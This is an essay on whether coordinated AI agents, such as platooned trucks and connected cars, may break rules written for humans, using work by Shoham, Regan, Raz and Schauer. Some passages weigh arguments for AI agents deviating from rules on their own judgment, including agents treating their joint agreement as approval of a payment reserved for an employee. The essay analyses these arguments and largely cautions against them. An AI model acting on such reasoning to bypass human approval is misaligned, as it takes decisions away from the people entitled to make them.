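# When coordinated AI agents may break rules written for people who cannot coordinate

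## What the rules are for, and what coordination changes

A truck platoon is a line of trucks that link their speed and braking electronically so that they can drive close together. In 2018 the truck maker MAN, the freight company DB Schenker and the Fresenius University of Applied Sciences put a platoon of two trucks into ordinary freight service on the motorway between Munich and Nuremberg. The trucks drove about 15 metres apart. German law requires at least 50 metres for trucks over 3.5 tonnes travelling faster than 50 km/h on a motorway, according to *Abstand halten*, a leaflet from BG Verkehr, the transport industry's accident insurer.

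The argument for the shorter gap is that electronically linked trucks do not need to allow for a human driver's reaction time. According to Deutsche Bahn's project report, *EDDI* (2019), the second truck brakes at practically the same moment as the first. One test driver recalled seeing the brake lights ahead and finding that the following truck was already slowing, before a driver could have lifted a foot from the accelerator. Over some 35,000 kilometres, the drivers had to override the system about once every 2,000 kilometres, and the following truck used three to four per cent less fuel than an identical truck driving alone.

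All of this was legal because the Bavarian interior ministry had issued an exemption. It capped the speed at 80 km/h and required the drivers to uncouple at motorway interchanges, before roadworks, on slopes steeper than four per cent and in dense traffic. Suppose two trucks had the same equipment but no exemption. Their control systems exchange braking plans many times a second and calculate, correctly, that the trucks can drive 15 metres apart without colliding. May they drive that close when the law still requires 50 metres?

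Most traffic, market and safety rules assume that people react slowly and seldom know what the strangers around them are about to do. AI agents that share their plans can sometimes break such a rule without harming each other, and people disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to break it.

A *coordinated deviation* is an act that breaks a rule and relies on an agreed or shared plan among several agents. An *outsider* is a person or system that the deviation affects but that takes no part in the plan and cannot see it, such as a car driver near a platoon of linked trucks. Indiana allows platoons on its roads. When asked whether motorists will know that they are near one, the state answers "Probably not", though the trucks may carry signs. A pair of linked trucks began carrying freight between Columbus and Indianapolis in 2025, with a purple light on the cab to show when the link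 is on. Lockridge (2025) explains in *Truck Platoon in Operation on I-70* that the light is there for the police. Motorists who have never heard of the light will not know what it means.

An act is *locally safe* if it is safe for the coordinating agents and the immediate scene, leaving aside later and wider effects. The German trial provides a small example of such effects. On a quarter of the trips, drivers kept following at less than the legal distance after uncoupling, for twelve minutes on average, although the link that had justified the short gap was off. The platooning itself may have been locally safe throughout, but the habit it left behind created a separate risk, partly for people who had nothing to do with the trial.

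### Social laws

Computer scientists faced an early version of this problem when they asked how robots with different programmers could share a building. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) first describes two extreme answers. One is for a single programmer to write the code for every robot and foresee every encounter. That is hopeless in a setting like the one Stanford researchers were then planning, with about a hundred robots roaming one building and members of the department each programming their own. The other is for the robots to settle each encounter as it happens, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller. They might then have to negotiate at every step, or overwhelm the controller with requests.

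Their middle course was the *social law*, a general rule that the designers fix in advance and every programmer builds in. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two collide head-on, and they don't have to discuss it. Each programmer gives up plans that use the left side but gets a guarantee about how the other robots will behave.

Such a law depends on what its subjects can do. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of a ban on dumping rubbish in public places, which assumes that people can recognise both rubbish and a public place. They showed this dependence mathematically for robots on a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns. For robots that cannot sense each other, they found a law that prevents all collisions by making every robot move constantly along a single winding circuit through every point of the grid. But a robot may then need on the order of *n*² steps to reach a neighbouring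 point. For robots that can perceive others one step away, they found a much better law, with one-way lanes, first-come, first-served junctions, and routes close to the best possible.

So more capable agents can live under a looser law, which is roughly what defenders of coordinated deviation believe about AI. In the grid, however, the designers change the law for all the robots at once, and their proof that no robots collide holds only if every programmer follows the law in force. The proof would not cover a sharp-sighted robot that cut across the circuit while the blind ones kept circling, even if it hit nothing. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to self-driving cars, with the same condition. Each car in their model keeps enough distance to stop safely and knows what the cars around it intend. They prove that the cars never collide, provided that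 all are of one type and all follow the protocol. The model does not include human drivers, who at best signal their intentions with an indicator.

A social law makes everyone's behaviour predictable, and an agent that breaks the law can exploit this. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, pointed out that an agent might do better by breaking the law so long as everyone else obeys it, and that the social-law approach avoided this problem only by assuming designers with full control over all the agents. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that obeying some laws may be irrational when different designers build the agents, and that the theory had neglected this. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* offers a partial remedy, in which the original designer keeps control of some reliable agents and makes them sophisticated enough to remove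 the others' temptation to cheat. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still lists why a self-interested agent complies, and what happens when some agents do not, among the field's basic questions.

In this literature, a cheat usually acts alone and gains at the expense of the agents that comply. Two trucks that agree to drive close together look more innocent, since neither takes anything from the other. But they may still resemble the lone cheat in relying on others to obey the ordinary rules. Their plan covers only their own movements, so they count on everyone else on the road to signal, stay in lane, and not cut into a 15-metre gap.

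Unlike the robots on the grid, which had "keep right" in their code, a language model can conclude that a rule does not apply to the case at hand. Older multi-agent systems encoded a rule as a formula, for instance that an agent owes a fee if it enters the park, and the agent's program applied it mechanically. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares this with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. It argues that a prompt telling the model never to cause harm, for example, is in effect a set of social laws in ordinary language, which the model has to interpret.

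### Four jobs a rule can do

Whether better coordination weakens the case for a rule depends on the rule's purpose. Four purposes matter most, and sharing plans affects them very differently.

Some rules stand in for coordination that people cannot manage. Two drivers approaching a crossing can often tell from the lanes where the other is heading, but, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein observe, neither knows how much getting through is worth to the other. They also have no time to discuss it. A traffic light settles the order without discussion, but it makes people wait at empty junctions. Agents that can share plans may not need such rules. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes a system that Dresner and Stone proposed in 2008, in which each approaching car asks a piece of software, the intersection manager, to reserve the patch of road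 it will need for the time it will need it. In simulations with balanced traffic, delays were drastically shorter than with traffic lights. A later version auctions the reservations, so drivers who care more about time can get preference.

This is the most favourable case for coordination, with two qualifications. First, the simulated gain assumes that every vehicle is autonomous. Cyclists and human drivers cannot make reservations, so they still need the light. Second, nobody in the simulation runs a red light, because the intersection manager replaces the light as the rule for everyone at the crossing, much as Shoham and Tennenholtz replaced the snaking circuit. The simulation therefore does not cover two cars that agree between themselves to cross on red.

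Other rules leave a margin for human limits. The standard example is following distance, which gives drivers time to notice that the vehicle ahead is braking. If a radio link cuts the reaction time to almost nothing, part of that distance seems unnecessary. The German trial was based on this reasoning, which is sound if only the two trucks are considered.

But the gap between trucks is also meant to let other vehicles overtake safely. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Space between moving vehicles* (2018), every driver must keep a distance that is "reasonable and prudent", and truck drivers outside built-up areas must also leave enough space for an overtaking vehicle to enter without danger. This second duty is owed to other road users and does not depend on how fast the truck driver reacts. In Austria, which also requires 50 metres between long vehicles on open roads, UVS Oberösterreich (2005),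 a regional administrative tribunal, held that the rule exists primarily to make overtaking possible and to keep trucks from forming columns. A platoon is such a column, so on that reading the rule's main purpose still applies, however fast the electronic link between the trucks is.

The German drivers' comments support this, perhaps unintentionally. They preferred a gap of 15 metres to one of 21 because fewer cars cut in between the trucks, and one driver would have gone down to 12. Cut-ins are a nuisance to truck drivers, but cutting in may be a car driver's only way to reach an exit, and the Ohio rule protects that manoeuvre. Ohio's legislators also did not think that having a common plan released a group from its duty to other road users. Drivers who travel together in a caravan or motorcade must leave gaps for overtaking vehicles too, and only funeral processions are exempt.

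A third kind of rule forbids coordination itself. Competition law bars rival sellers from agreeing on prices because such *collusion* lets them charge buyers more than the competitive price. A better ability to share plans strengthens the case for this rule, because it makes collusion easier. It doesn't matter that the sellers don't harm each other, since they are the ones who profit.

Finally, some rules reserve a decision for someone else. A company may let an AI agent prepare payments but require an employee to approve each one. Similarly, the Louisiana State Legislature allows a vehicle platoon only if the state police and a second department have approved its operator's plan. Such rules may partly guard against mistakes, in which case a second agent that checks the first one's work does some good. But they also settle who is entitled to decide. If ten agents confer, agree that a payment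 is sound, and treat their agreement as approval, they have taken the decision away from the employee, even if the payment is sound.

A single rule can do several of these jobs, as the truck gap does, and agents that want to break it will tend to notice the job they have made unnecessary. The platoon's engineers can measure reaction time to the millisecond, but the data the trucks exchange does not show that another driver wanted to pull into the gap.

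### Two kinds of conduct and three positions

*Rule-based conduct* means following a rule even when breaking it seems better in the particular case. *Outcome-based conduct* means choosing the act with the best expected result, whether or not a rule forbids it. The two lead to the same act most of the time, since breaking a sensible rule usually makes things worse. They differ in cases like that of the two trucks without an exemption, where the agents calculate that compliance uses more fuel and protects nobody.

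Rule-based conduct need not be blind to results. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat rules as stored results of earlier bargaining. Ideally, on their account, everyone whom a decision affects would negotiate over it. That is rarely feasible, so people and machines fall back on cheaper methods, such as imagining how the negotiation would go or applying a rule that an earlier one produced. An agent should pick the method *m* that gives the largest value of

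$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\right]$$

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement that the method leads to, Δ*u*ᵢ is what the *i*-th affected party gains from it compared with not cooperating, *N* is the number of affected parties, and *C* is the cost of using the method, including computation and the effort of finding out what others want. Following a stored rule keeps *C* low and accepts that the rule will sometimes fit badly. Fresh bargaining fits better and costs more.

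Sharing plans greatly lowers *C* for AI agents, which gives them a reason to bargain afresh where people would have followed the rule. But *C* falls only among the agents that are connected. The product multiplies the gains of all the affected parties, including outsiders, so it is zero if even one of them gains nothing. Two connected trucks can easily find out each other's interests, but finding out the interests of the people in the car behind them is as hard as ever. If the calculation leaves those people out, it no longer solves the bargaining problem for everyone affected.

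People who have thought about such cases hold one of three views. The first is that a coordinated deviation is justified if its expected results, for everyone it affects, are better than those of compliance. The second is that agents should keep to the rule even when they are confident that breaking it would do no harm, and should leave it to the rule-maker to change a rule that no longer fits. The third is that agents may deviate only under a *granted exception*, a departure from the rule that the rule-maker has allowed in advance and on stated conditions, as Bavaria did for the trucks.

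## The case for judging a deviation by its outcome

Traffic rules exist largely to prevent crashes. If several vehicles can keep everyone affected safer by breaking a rule together than by following it, requiring them to follow it defeats the rule's purpose. British law already accepts this reasoning for human drivers. Driving on a pavement is an offence, but under the Road Traffic Act 1988 drivers are not convicted if they prove they did it to save a life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency.

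An independent expert group applied the same reasoning to *connected and automated vehicles* (CAVs), which drive themselves and exchange data with other vehicles or the road. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues, 2020), the group's report for the European Commission, states that "traffic rules are a means to road safety, not an end in themselves". Its Recommendation 4 gives lawmakers three options when a rule gets in the way of safety. They can change the rule, or have the vehicle hand control to a human, who decides whether to break it. They can also let the vehicle break the rule, provided that it can explain why, and leave the courts to decide afterwards whether safety justified the breach.

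Handing control to a human driver takes time that an emergency may not allow. The report cites a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to respond to a sudden failure just before a curve, and none kept the car on the road. So unless lawmakers have foreseen the situation and changed the rule, the vehicle has to make the quickest decisions itself.

Bonnefon and colleagues limit when a better overall outcome can justify a breach. They hold that comfort and efficiency never do, so two trucks could not justify an illegally short gap just by saving fuel. Their first recommendation is that no category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, should face more risk from CAVs than from conventional driving, and that cleaner air or shorter queues cannot make up for extra injuries. Each new model and software update has to meet this standard, so a good fleet average is not enough.

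### Where compliance adds risk

Three members of the group, Nick Reed, Paula Palade and Marieke Martens, then worked with two other researchers on how a vehicle might decide when to break a rule. Their paper, *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021), starts with the discretion that traffic law leaves to drivers. Drivers must show "due care" and "reasonable consideration", and they learn what those terms require from training and experience. A driver may go through a red light to let an ambulance past. Police overlook many small breaches and never see most of the others. A CAV, however, records its speed and braking continuously, so every breach leaves a trace. Its engineers must also decide in advance how much discretion it will have.

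Reed and colleagues looked at speeding and mounting the kerb to test whether strict compliance is the safe choice. They drew on informal talks with industry experts and on replies to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales. In one speeding case, a car is overtaking at the speed limit when another vehicle appears in the oncoming lane. If the car keeps to the limit, it spends longer on the wrong side of the road than if it speeds up for a few seconds. In another, a car enters a zone with a lower limit. It can brake sharply to comply at the sign, which may surprise the driver behind, or slow down smoothly and briefly exceed the new limit.

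A car might mount the kerb to avoid hitting someone, to make way for an emergency vehicle, or to let another vehicle through a narrow street. The calculation weighs the likelihood and severity of a collision if the car stayed on the road against the dangers of leaving it, including a burst tyre or a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. Most of the proposals allow the manoeuvre only at low speed. Some also forbid the car to seem threatening, for instance by driving close to people sitting outside a café. That condition is easy to overlook because frightening people without touching them does not count as a crash in a safety calculation.

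These cases show that obeying a rule can be more dangerous than breaking it, but not how often, since Reed and colleagues give no crash figures for either. They do cite a study by Goodall (2021) in which other vehicles hit automated vehicles from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven ones. Goodall thought the automated vehicles' tendency to stop, or stay stopped, at junctions probably contributed. Reed and colleagues conclude that other road users need to be able to predict what a CAV will do, which gives some support to both sides. A car is dangerous if it stops unexpectedly, but also if it drives through a red light when others expect it to stop. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a car running the light might be driving without reasonable consideration for others.

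### Why not a separate rulebook

Reed and colleagues reject the idea of writing new rules for CAVs with the exceptions spelled out, because they think nobody could list them all. For example, a rule that let a CAV speed to complete an overtaking manoeuvre would have to cover the weather, the road surface, the speed of the oncoming vehicle and the people nearby, and every other traffic rule would need similar treatment. The experts could not agree even about speeding and kerbs, which are relatively simple. The situations that most need an exception are also unusual ones that drafters are unlikely to foresee.

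They also doubt that a vehicle could learn the exceptions from examples. Crashes are rare, so no collection of driving data covers every kind. A system trained on such data would copy what drivers did without learning why it was right, so it would have no basis for deciding what to do in a new situation. It also could not justify its decision to a court. This last objection is dated, since it concerned the driving systems of 2021 and language models now give reasons fluently. But the reason a model gives may not be what actually produced the act, which is what a court would want to know.

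### Ethical goal functions

Reed and colleagues propose an *ethical goal function*, a formula that people write in advance to score a vehicle's possible actions by how well they serve society's values, with road safety first. In their hybrid system, neural networks would recognise objects and handle ordinary driving, explicit code would keep the vehicle within stated limits, and the goal function would rank the options where the traffic rules are inadequate.

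To choose a speed, the vehicle would estimate the collision risk at each speed open to it, given the road, the weather, its own condition and the behaviour of other road users. It would use its own sensors and any information other vehicles sent. It would then score each speed and choose the one with the highest score, even if that speed was above the limit. It would use a similar calculation to decide whether to mount a pavement, and how.

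The score need not depend only on who ends up hurt. Reed and colleagues base their proposal on *augmented utilitarianism*, a framework from the AI researcher Nadisha-Marie Aliman. A classical utilitarian function, as they describe it, evaluates a snapshot of the final result. An augmented one adds up value over the whole course of an event and can also take account of who acts, what kind of act it is and how it looks to someone watching. They give no formula, but one way to write the idea is

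$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\;E\left[\int_{0}^{T}U(\text{agent},\,a,\,\text{affected},\,\text{perceiver},\,t)\,dt\right]$$

where *A* is the set of acts open to the vehicle, *T* is how long the event lasts, *U* is the score at each moment, and *a*\* is the act that the vehicle chooses. With a function like this, a car that passes close to the café can score worse than one that waits, although neither touches anyone. The function could even carry a penalty for breaking a rule as such. So outcome-based conduct doesn't have to treat rule-breaking as free, and an objection that it ignores predictability or fear applies only to a cruder version.

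Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) leave the choice of values more open in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. They treat road users as having claims on how the vehicle behaves, and offer several decision rules for reconciling those claims. Each rule can reflect a different moral position. They aim to find out which behaviour people would accept.

Reed and colleagues insist that legislators should define the function, not the manufacturer or the vehicle. If manufacturers defined it, a car's behaviour in an emergency would depend on its brand, and the developers they spoke to said they would rather have clear guidance. Reed and colleagues also reject a proposal by Contissa and colleagues (2017) for an "ethical knob" that would let a passenger set the car to favour third parties, favour its passengers or treat everyone equally. A pedestrian might die because a passenger chose a selfish setting,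 and manufacturers would still have to decide what each setting meant.

An international body such as the UN's road safety forum would design the framework, and each country would fill in its own values, with a minister answerable for them. Researchers would test the function in simulation, and the public would have a say before it became law. Co-author Leon Kester stressed in Flinders University's *How robots can rule roads* (2021) that society must also be able to revise the function if the results no longer match its goals. Manufacturers could still make one car sportier than another, but only within the function's limits.

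Reed and colleagues would support two CAVs that broke a rule under a shared plan if that plan scored best on a function that a legislature had enacted. They would not support the vehicles if they had scored the plan on a function of their own, even if they calculated correctly. This proposal is close to a granted exception because the legislature approves the scoring in advance, but the legislature doesn't have to list the circumstances in which a vehicle may depart from a rule.

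Reed and colleagues leave the hardest part of the proposal undone. They did not build or test an ethical goal function, and no legislature had supplied one when they wrote. Statutes can use words like "reasonable", but a formula needs numbers, including some for how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable to protect a passenger. They report that everyone who answered an online poll at a 2021 conference agreed that safety should come before comfort and travel time. That was probably the easiest question to agree on, and the answer does not settle whose safety should come first.

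### Cooperating with whoever else cooperates

So far the argument would apply even to a car with no one to coordinate with. The philosopher Donald Regan gives a reason to think that coordination strengthens it. For example, two automated cars might have stopped opposite each other in a narrow street, each beside its own kerb, when an ambulance needs to pass between them. If both move partly onto the pavement, the ambulance gets through. If neither does, it waits for the street to clear. If only one does, the gap is still too narrow, and that car has moved onto the pavement for nothing.

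The table gives the value of each result, using numbers from an example in Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). His agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button to push or leave alone.

| | Second car mounts the kerb | Second car stays on the road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car mounts the kerb** | 10 | 0 |
| **First car stays on the road** | 0 | 6 |

Each number is the value of the result as a whole, so the cars have no conflict of interest. If the second car stays on the road, the first achieves 6 by staying and 0 by mounting, so it should stay. The same is true of the second car if the first stays. So when both stay, each has done the best it can given what the other does, yet together they achieve 6 when they could have achieved 10.

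According to *act-utilitarianism*, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. Both cars meet that standard if they both stay, and also if they both mount the kerb, so the theory doesn't distinguish the better result from the worse one. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate" for this reason. He argues that every agent acts rightly by this standard whenever they produce the best joint result, but that they can also all act rightly without producing it.

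The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill will find their way to the best result if they know the facts and know that they share a goal. By similar reasoning, it may seem obvious that both cars should mount. Regan agrees that this is obvious in some sense, but says that act-utilitarianism does not imply it. Under act-utilitarianism, if the other car in fact stays where it is, for whatever reason, staying is the right act.

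Another of Regan's examples shows that similar agents sometimes need to act differently. Suppose the street is wider, so that the ambulance can pass if just one car mounts the kerb. That result is worth 4. If both cars mount the kerb, the ambulance still passes but they disturb more pedestrians, so the result is worth 3. If neither does, the result is worth 0. The best result requires two identical cars in identical positions to behave differently, which they can easily arrange if they can talk.

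Regan's own theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, directs each agent to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, in order to produce the best consequences possible given how everyone else behaves. An agent does this in five steps:

1. It holds itself ready to take part in a joint effort.
2. It works out which other agents are willing to take part and understand the situation.
3. It finds out how the remaining agents are behaving, or how they would react.
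4. It identifies the best joint plan for the cooperators in light of that behaviour.
5. It does its own part in the plan.

If nobody else is willing, the agent does the best it can alone. Regan proves that the agents who follow these steps, however many there are, achieve the best result they can as a group.

The second step is difficult for people. Regan describes many cases where cooperation breaks down because one party wrongly thinks the other is selfish, or wrongly thinks the other suspects it of being selfish. Two connected cars, however, can exchange offers and confirmations before either moves. This is probably the best argument for coordinated deviation in particular. If two cars each considered mounting the kerb alone, both would be right to stay off it, and the ambulance would wait. If the rule requires cars to stay on the road and only a shared plan can achieve the better result,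 judging each car's breach separately will miss the benefit.

However, the theory is more demanding than it may look. Regan's cooperators aim at the best result for everyone, so two trucks that work together only to cut their own fuel bills do not qualify. They must also get the facts right. Sobel (2010) points out in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, a review of the book, that Regan deals only with "fully objective" theories, in which what an agent ought to do does not depend on its possibly mistaken beliefs. Two cars that sincerely tried to follow the five steps but overlooked a child on the pavement would have failed to follow them.

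Regan's theory also has a gap, which he discusses at length. His proof counts the consequences of the acts that agents choose but leaves out any other consequences of how they choose. He imagines a mad telepath who will bomb Macy's department store if Whiff reasons as a co-operative utilitarian, so it would be better for Whiff to reason in some other way. Regan argues that no consequentialist theory can be perfect in this respect, and he considers the defect tolerable because we rarely meet mad telepaths.

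He may be right about people, who mostly make such decisions in private. But if the public learns that automated cars decide together when to obey the law, people may change their behaviour whatever the cars do on a given day. Pedestrians might keep further from the kerb, or drivers might stop assuming that an automated car will wait at a red light. The way the cars decide would then have effects even if nobody could read minds.

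### Whether better-informed agents escape the rule

Even if mounting the kerb is the best thing the two cars could do, the law might still bind them not to do it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when authority binds, which he called the *normal justification thesis*, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). It says that a person normally has authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to you by accepting their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz restated the account and answered some of its critics in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

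The German rule on the distance between trucks is an example. A truck driver has reason not to hit the vehicle ahead and not to shut out overtaking vehicles. Judging a safe gap at 80 km/h is hard, and most drivers will probably act on those reasons better by keeping 50 metres than by trusting their own estimates. If so, the rule binds them. In Raz's view, it then replaces their judgement about the gap, so they shouldn't reconsider the gap each time they could save fuel by driving closer.

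The same reasoning seems to exempt two linked trucks that can calculate a safe gap better than the legislature could. Quigley explains that Raz exempts people from authority in any field where they are experts, and argues that this exemption is too simple. People who are not experts can still spot an error in a law when they happen to have special information about one application of it, which Quigley calls *accidental expertise*. The term fits coordinating agents well, since a truck's control system may have no general knowledge of road safety but still have exact information about when the truck ahead will brake.

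Quigley concludes that nobody can specify in advance where such piecemeal authority holds. This is awkward for designers of AI agents. If something an agent happens to know can release it from a rule at any moment, the agent has to keep checking whether it has been released. Much of the benefit of a rule is that it saves the agent from making that judgement.

The main reply in defense of authority is that better information about the case at hand might not replace the authority's role in coordinating everyone else. A driver who knew everything about road engineering would still need a rule or a custom to know which side of the road others will use. Other drivers' expectations are among the reasons that apply to a driver, so Raz's own test requires showing that the linked trucks would comply better with all their reasons, including these, by setting the rule aside. Knowing each other's braking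 plans doesn't help the trucks comply with the reasons those expectations create.

The reply is stronger the more people rely on the rule. Many drivers count on a 50-metre gap in dense traffic, but nobody does on an empty motorway at three in the morning, so there the trucks' better information may well free them from the rule. Even then, the trucks must be good at telling which situation they are in, because Raz's thesis compares ways of deciding rather than single decisions. An agent that judged correctly tonight but misjudged enough other nights would do better to always treat the rule as binding.

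Some philosophers think Raz's test leaves out something about who made the rule. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that it does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Reed and colleagues seem to share that concern. If a manufacturer wrote a slightly better goal function than parliament did, its cars might, by Raz's thesis alone, have good reason to follow the manufacturer's. Reed and colleagues would still want the cars to follow parliament's, because the public can hold members of parliament to account.

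### The test as an inequality

The ambulance example assumed that both cars would carry out the plan. In practice one of them might lose its connection, or stop because a child had stepped in front of it. The outcome-based test can allow for this, and for the effect on people outside the plan, if it approves a coordinated deviation only when

$$B>pH+C$$

Here *B* is the benefit over obeying the rule if the plan works, *p* is the chance that the plan fails, and *H* is the harm of failure, measured by how much worse the result is than if the plan had worked. *C* is the burden on outsiders whether or not the plan works. A pedestrian's injuries in a failed manoeuvre count towards *H*, but the fright and inconvenience that even a successful manoeuvre causes count towards *C*.

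Suppose the numbers in the ambulance table covered only the patient and the people in the two cars. If the plan works, the result is worth 10, compared with 6 if both cars stay on the road, so *B* is 4. If one car fails to move, the result is worth 0, so *H* is 10. If this happens one time in ten, *pH* is 1, which is less than *B*, so the cars should mount the kerb. Expected values give the same answer, since the plan is worth 9 on average, 3 more than staying on the road.

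The result changes when we include the people on the pavement. A wheelchair user has to back into a doorway, a parent pulls a child out of the way, and everyone who sees it learns that the kerb does not keep cars out. Suppose these harms come to 3.5 on the same scale. The right-hand side becomes 1 plus 3.5, or 4.5, which is more than the benefit of 4, so the cars should stay on the road. If they had left these harms out, they would have gone ahead and been wrong by their own standard.

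The numbers are invented, and the verdict could change with different ones. If the pavements were empty and *C* were only 0.5, the cars should go. If the delay would almost certainly kill the patient, *B* might be large enough to outweigh the harm even on a crowded pavement. So someone who judges by outcomes can take harm to outsiders into account without giving up the view, and still approve of many deviations.

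But better coordination, through a faster link and a more reliable plan, reduces only *p*, the chance of failure. With *C* at 3.5, the cars could pass the test by getting *p* below one in twenty. With *C* at 4 or more, even a plan that never failed would not pass. Engineers who respond to every objection by improving the connection between the vehicles may be reducing *p* when *C* is already too high for the cars to pass.

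*C* is also the hardest term to estimate, since the people on the pavement send the cars no data. Part of *C* may also be too small to notice in any one case. One car on a pavement will hardly change how people walk, but a thousand might. If each pair of cars counts only the effect of its own manoeuvre, it will estimate this part of *C* as close to zero. Regan also discusses the similar, familiar problem of people who take a short cut across a lawn and together kill the grass, although no single crossing does noticeable damage.

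A legislature could partly address this by writing a minimum value for *C* into the goal function, based on what happens when many vehicles behave the same way. Cars with no information about the people around them would then have to use that minimum instead of treating *C* as zero.

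## The case for keeping to the rule

A legislature that distrusted the cars' estimates of harm to pedestrians could go beyond setting a minimum for *C* and forbid automated cars to mount the kerb. It would expect them to obey even when they are right that mounting it would be better. The ban looks crude because obedience clearly gives the worse result in some cases, and the best argument for the ban accepts this.

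The argument draws most on the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, whose *Playing by the Rules* (1991) defends rules as a way of dividing power among decision-makers. Schauer's article *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) summarises the account. For Schauer, a rule is a generalisation that fits its purpose imperfectly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds from driving and allows some reckless adults to drive.

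People can treat such a generalisation as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever following it would not serve its purpose, or they can treat it as *entrenched*, so that it gives them a reason to act even then. Only the second is rule-based decision-making in Schauer's sense. If two linked trucks keep 50 metres apart only when they calculate that 50 metres is useful, the rule has no effect on their spacing.

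Schauer also describes a position in between, *rule-sensitive particularism*, in which someone makes the best decision in each case but counts the value of having the rule as one consideration. A car whose goal function penalized breaking rules would work roughly this way.

### Why a rule-maker can want obedience anyway

Obeying an entrenched rule sometimes gives bad results, but so does letting people decide when to break it, because they will sometimes misjudge which cases are exceptions. Schauer compares a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one that produces ten. It is reasonable to prefer the first, even though each of its six mistakes, looked at alone, seems a good reason to allow an exception.

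Suppose that connected cars have a thousand occasions to consider mounting the kerb. If they always stay on the road, they are wrong six times, each time delaying an ambulance when the delay matters. If they decide for themselves, they let those six ambulances through but wrongly mount the kerb on ten other occasions, perhaps because their sensors missed someone. A legislature that let them decide would be trading six mistakes for ten. The size of the mistakes matters too. If delaying an ambulance did twice as much harm as wrongly mounting the kerb, always staying on the road would do 12 units of harm and letting the cars decide would do 10, so letting them decide would be the better policy.

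This argument depends on how good the agents are, and Schauer does not claim that following the rule is always better. If better software cut the ten mistakes to three, the count would favour discretion. But the rule-maker would need good evidence of the improvement, and an agent's own confidence is poor evidence. Schauer points out that decision-makers may underestimate how often they go wrong, so it can be reasonable to give up some discretion in advance. The rule-maker must also consider all the agents that will use the discretion, including the badly built ones.

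A second argument, which does not depend on error rates, is that being right about how to improve a rule does not give someone the authority to change it. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Suppose Congress correctly concluded that thirty-five would now serve the original purpose better. Most people would still say that Congress had no business changing the number, because it cannot amend the Constitution by itself. The same argument applies to the ten agents that approve a payment in an employee's place, even if their approval would serve the rule's purpose better.

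Schauer concludes from this that a rule-maker may be right to try to stop an agent from breaking a rule even when the agent is right to break it. He calls this odd result the *asymmetry of authority*. Even if an agent ought always to do what it judges best, it doesn't follow that the rule-maker ought to let it.

One way to keep agents to the rule is to punish every breach, including those that turn out well. American courts do something similar when they exclude illegally obtained evidence, even if seizing it was the best thing to do. Schauer doubts that most societies could keep punishing people who turned out to be right. His alternative is to punish only the breaches that turn out badly, but very severely. An agent that gains 1 from a justified breach and loses 19 from an unjustified one should break the rule only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that the breach is justified.

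In *The Gap* (1991), Larry Alexander, also a legal philosopher, doubts that this would work. He thinks too many people would still break rules in the mistaken belief that they were justified, and that punishing honest mistakes so harshly would feel wrong. The title refers to the gap between what someone has reason to do and what the rule-maker has reason to require. The best available rule can lack an exception that one agent correctly sees, because other agents would apply the exception wrongly too often. Alexander later developed this argument with the legal scholar Emily Sherwin.

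Alexander argues that if the rule-maker tried to close the gap by writing the agent's reasoning into the rule, the rule would be almost useless. It would read "follow this rule unless the reasons for breaking it are stronger", and every agent would be back to judging each case. A rule can instead allow a breach only for reasons above a certain weight. But an agent's reasons may justify a breach and still fall just below that threshold, so the gap remains.

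Alexander argues that people who are too fallible to judge single cases may still be fit to write rules, because rule-makers may have more expertise or better conditions for deciding. A legislature has months to think and crash records from a whole country, while two cars in a narrow street may have half a second. But the cars can see the street, and the legislature can't.

### The charge of rule worship

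*Rule-consequentialism* is a moral theory built on this reasoning. Under it, an act is right if it conforms to the set of rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. Applying the theory to the kerb means asking what would happen if all automated cars accepted a rule that let them mount it. The answer includes the cumulative effects that each pair of cars would leave out.

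The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this sort of view "rule worship". If a rule is meant to produce good results, and breaking it today would produce better ones, someone who still obeys seems to care more about the rule than about its purpose. Hurd's *Challenging Authority* (1991) raises a related problem about law. The idea that a law binds people simply because it is the law appears to require "an abandonment of reason".

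One reply is that the charge of rule worship assumes an agent knows when it is facing a real exception. A justified breach and a mistaken one can look the same to the agent, so a policy of breaking the rule whenever that seems best will produce both. An agent that keeps to the rule because doing so leads to fewer mistakes is not worshipping it. But this reply defends the rule-maker better than it defends the agent. Alexander grants that an agent should disobey if it really is in an exceptional case and has taken the damage to the rule into account.

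That concession matters less for machines than for people. A legislature can threaten or educate human drivers, but it cannot stop them from reconsidering on the spot whether to follow the rule. The manufacturer of an automated car decides whether the car will reconsider at all. It makes that choice for thousands of cars at once, much as a rule-maker does, so the rule-maker's reasons apply to it directly.

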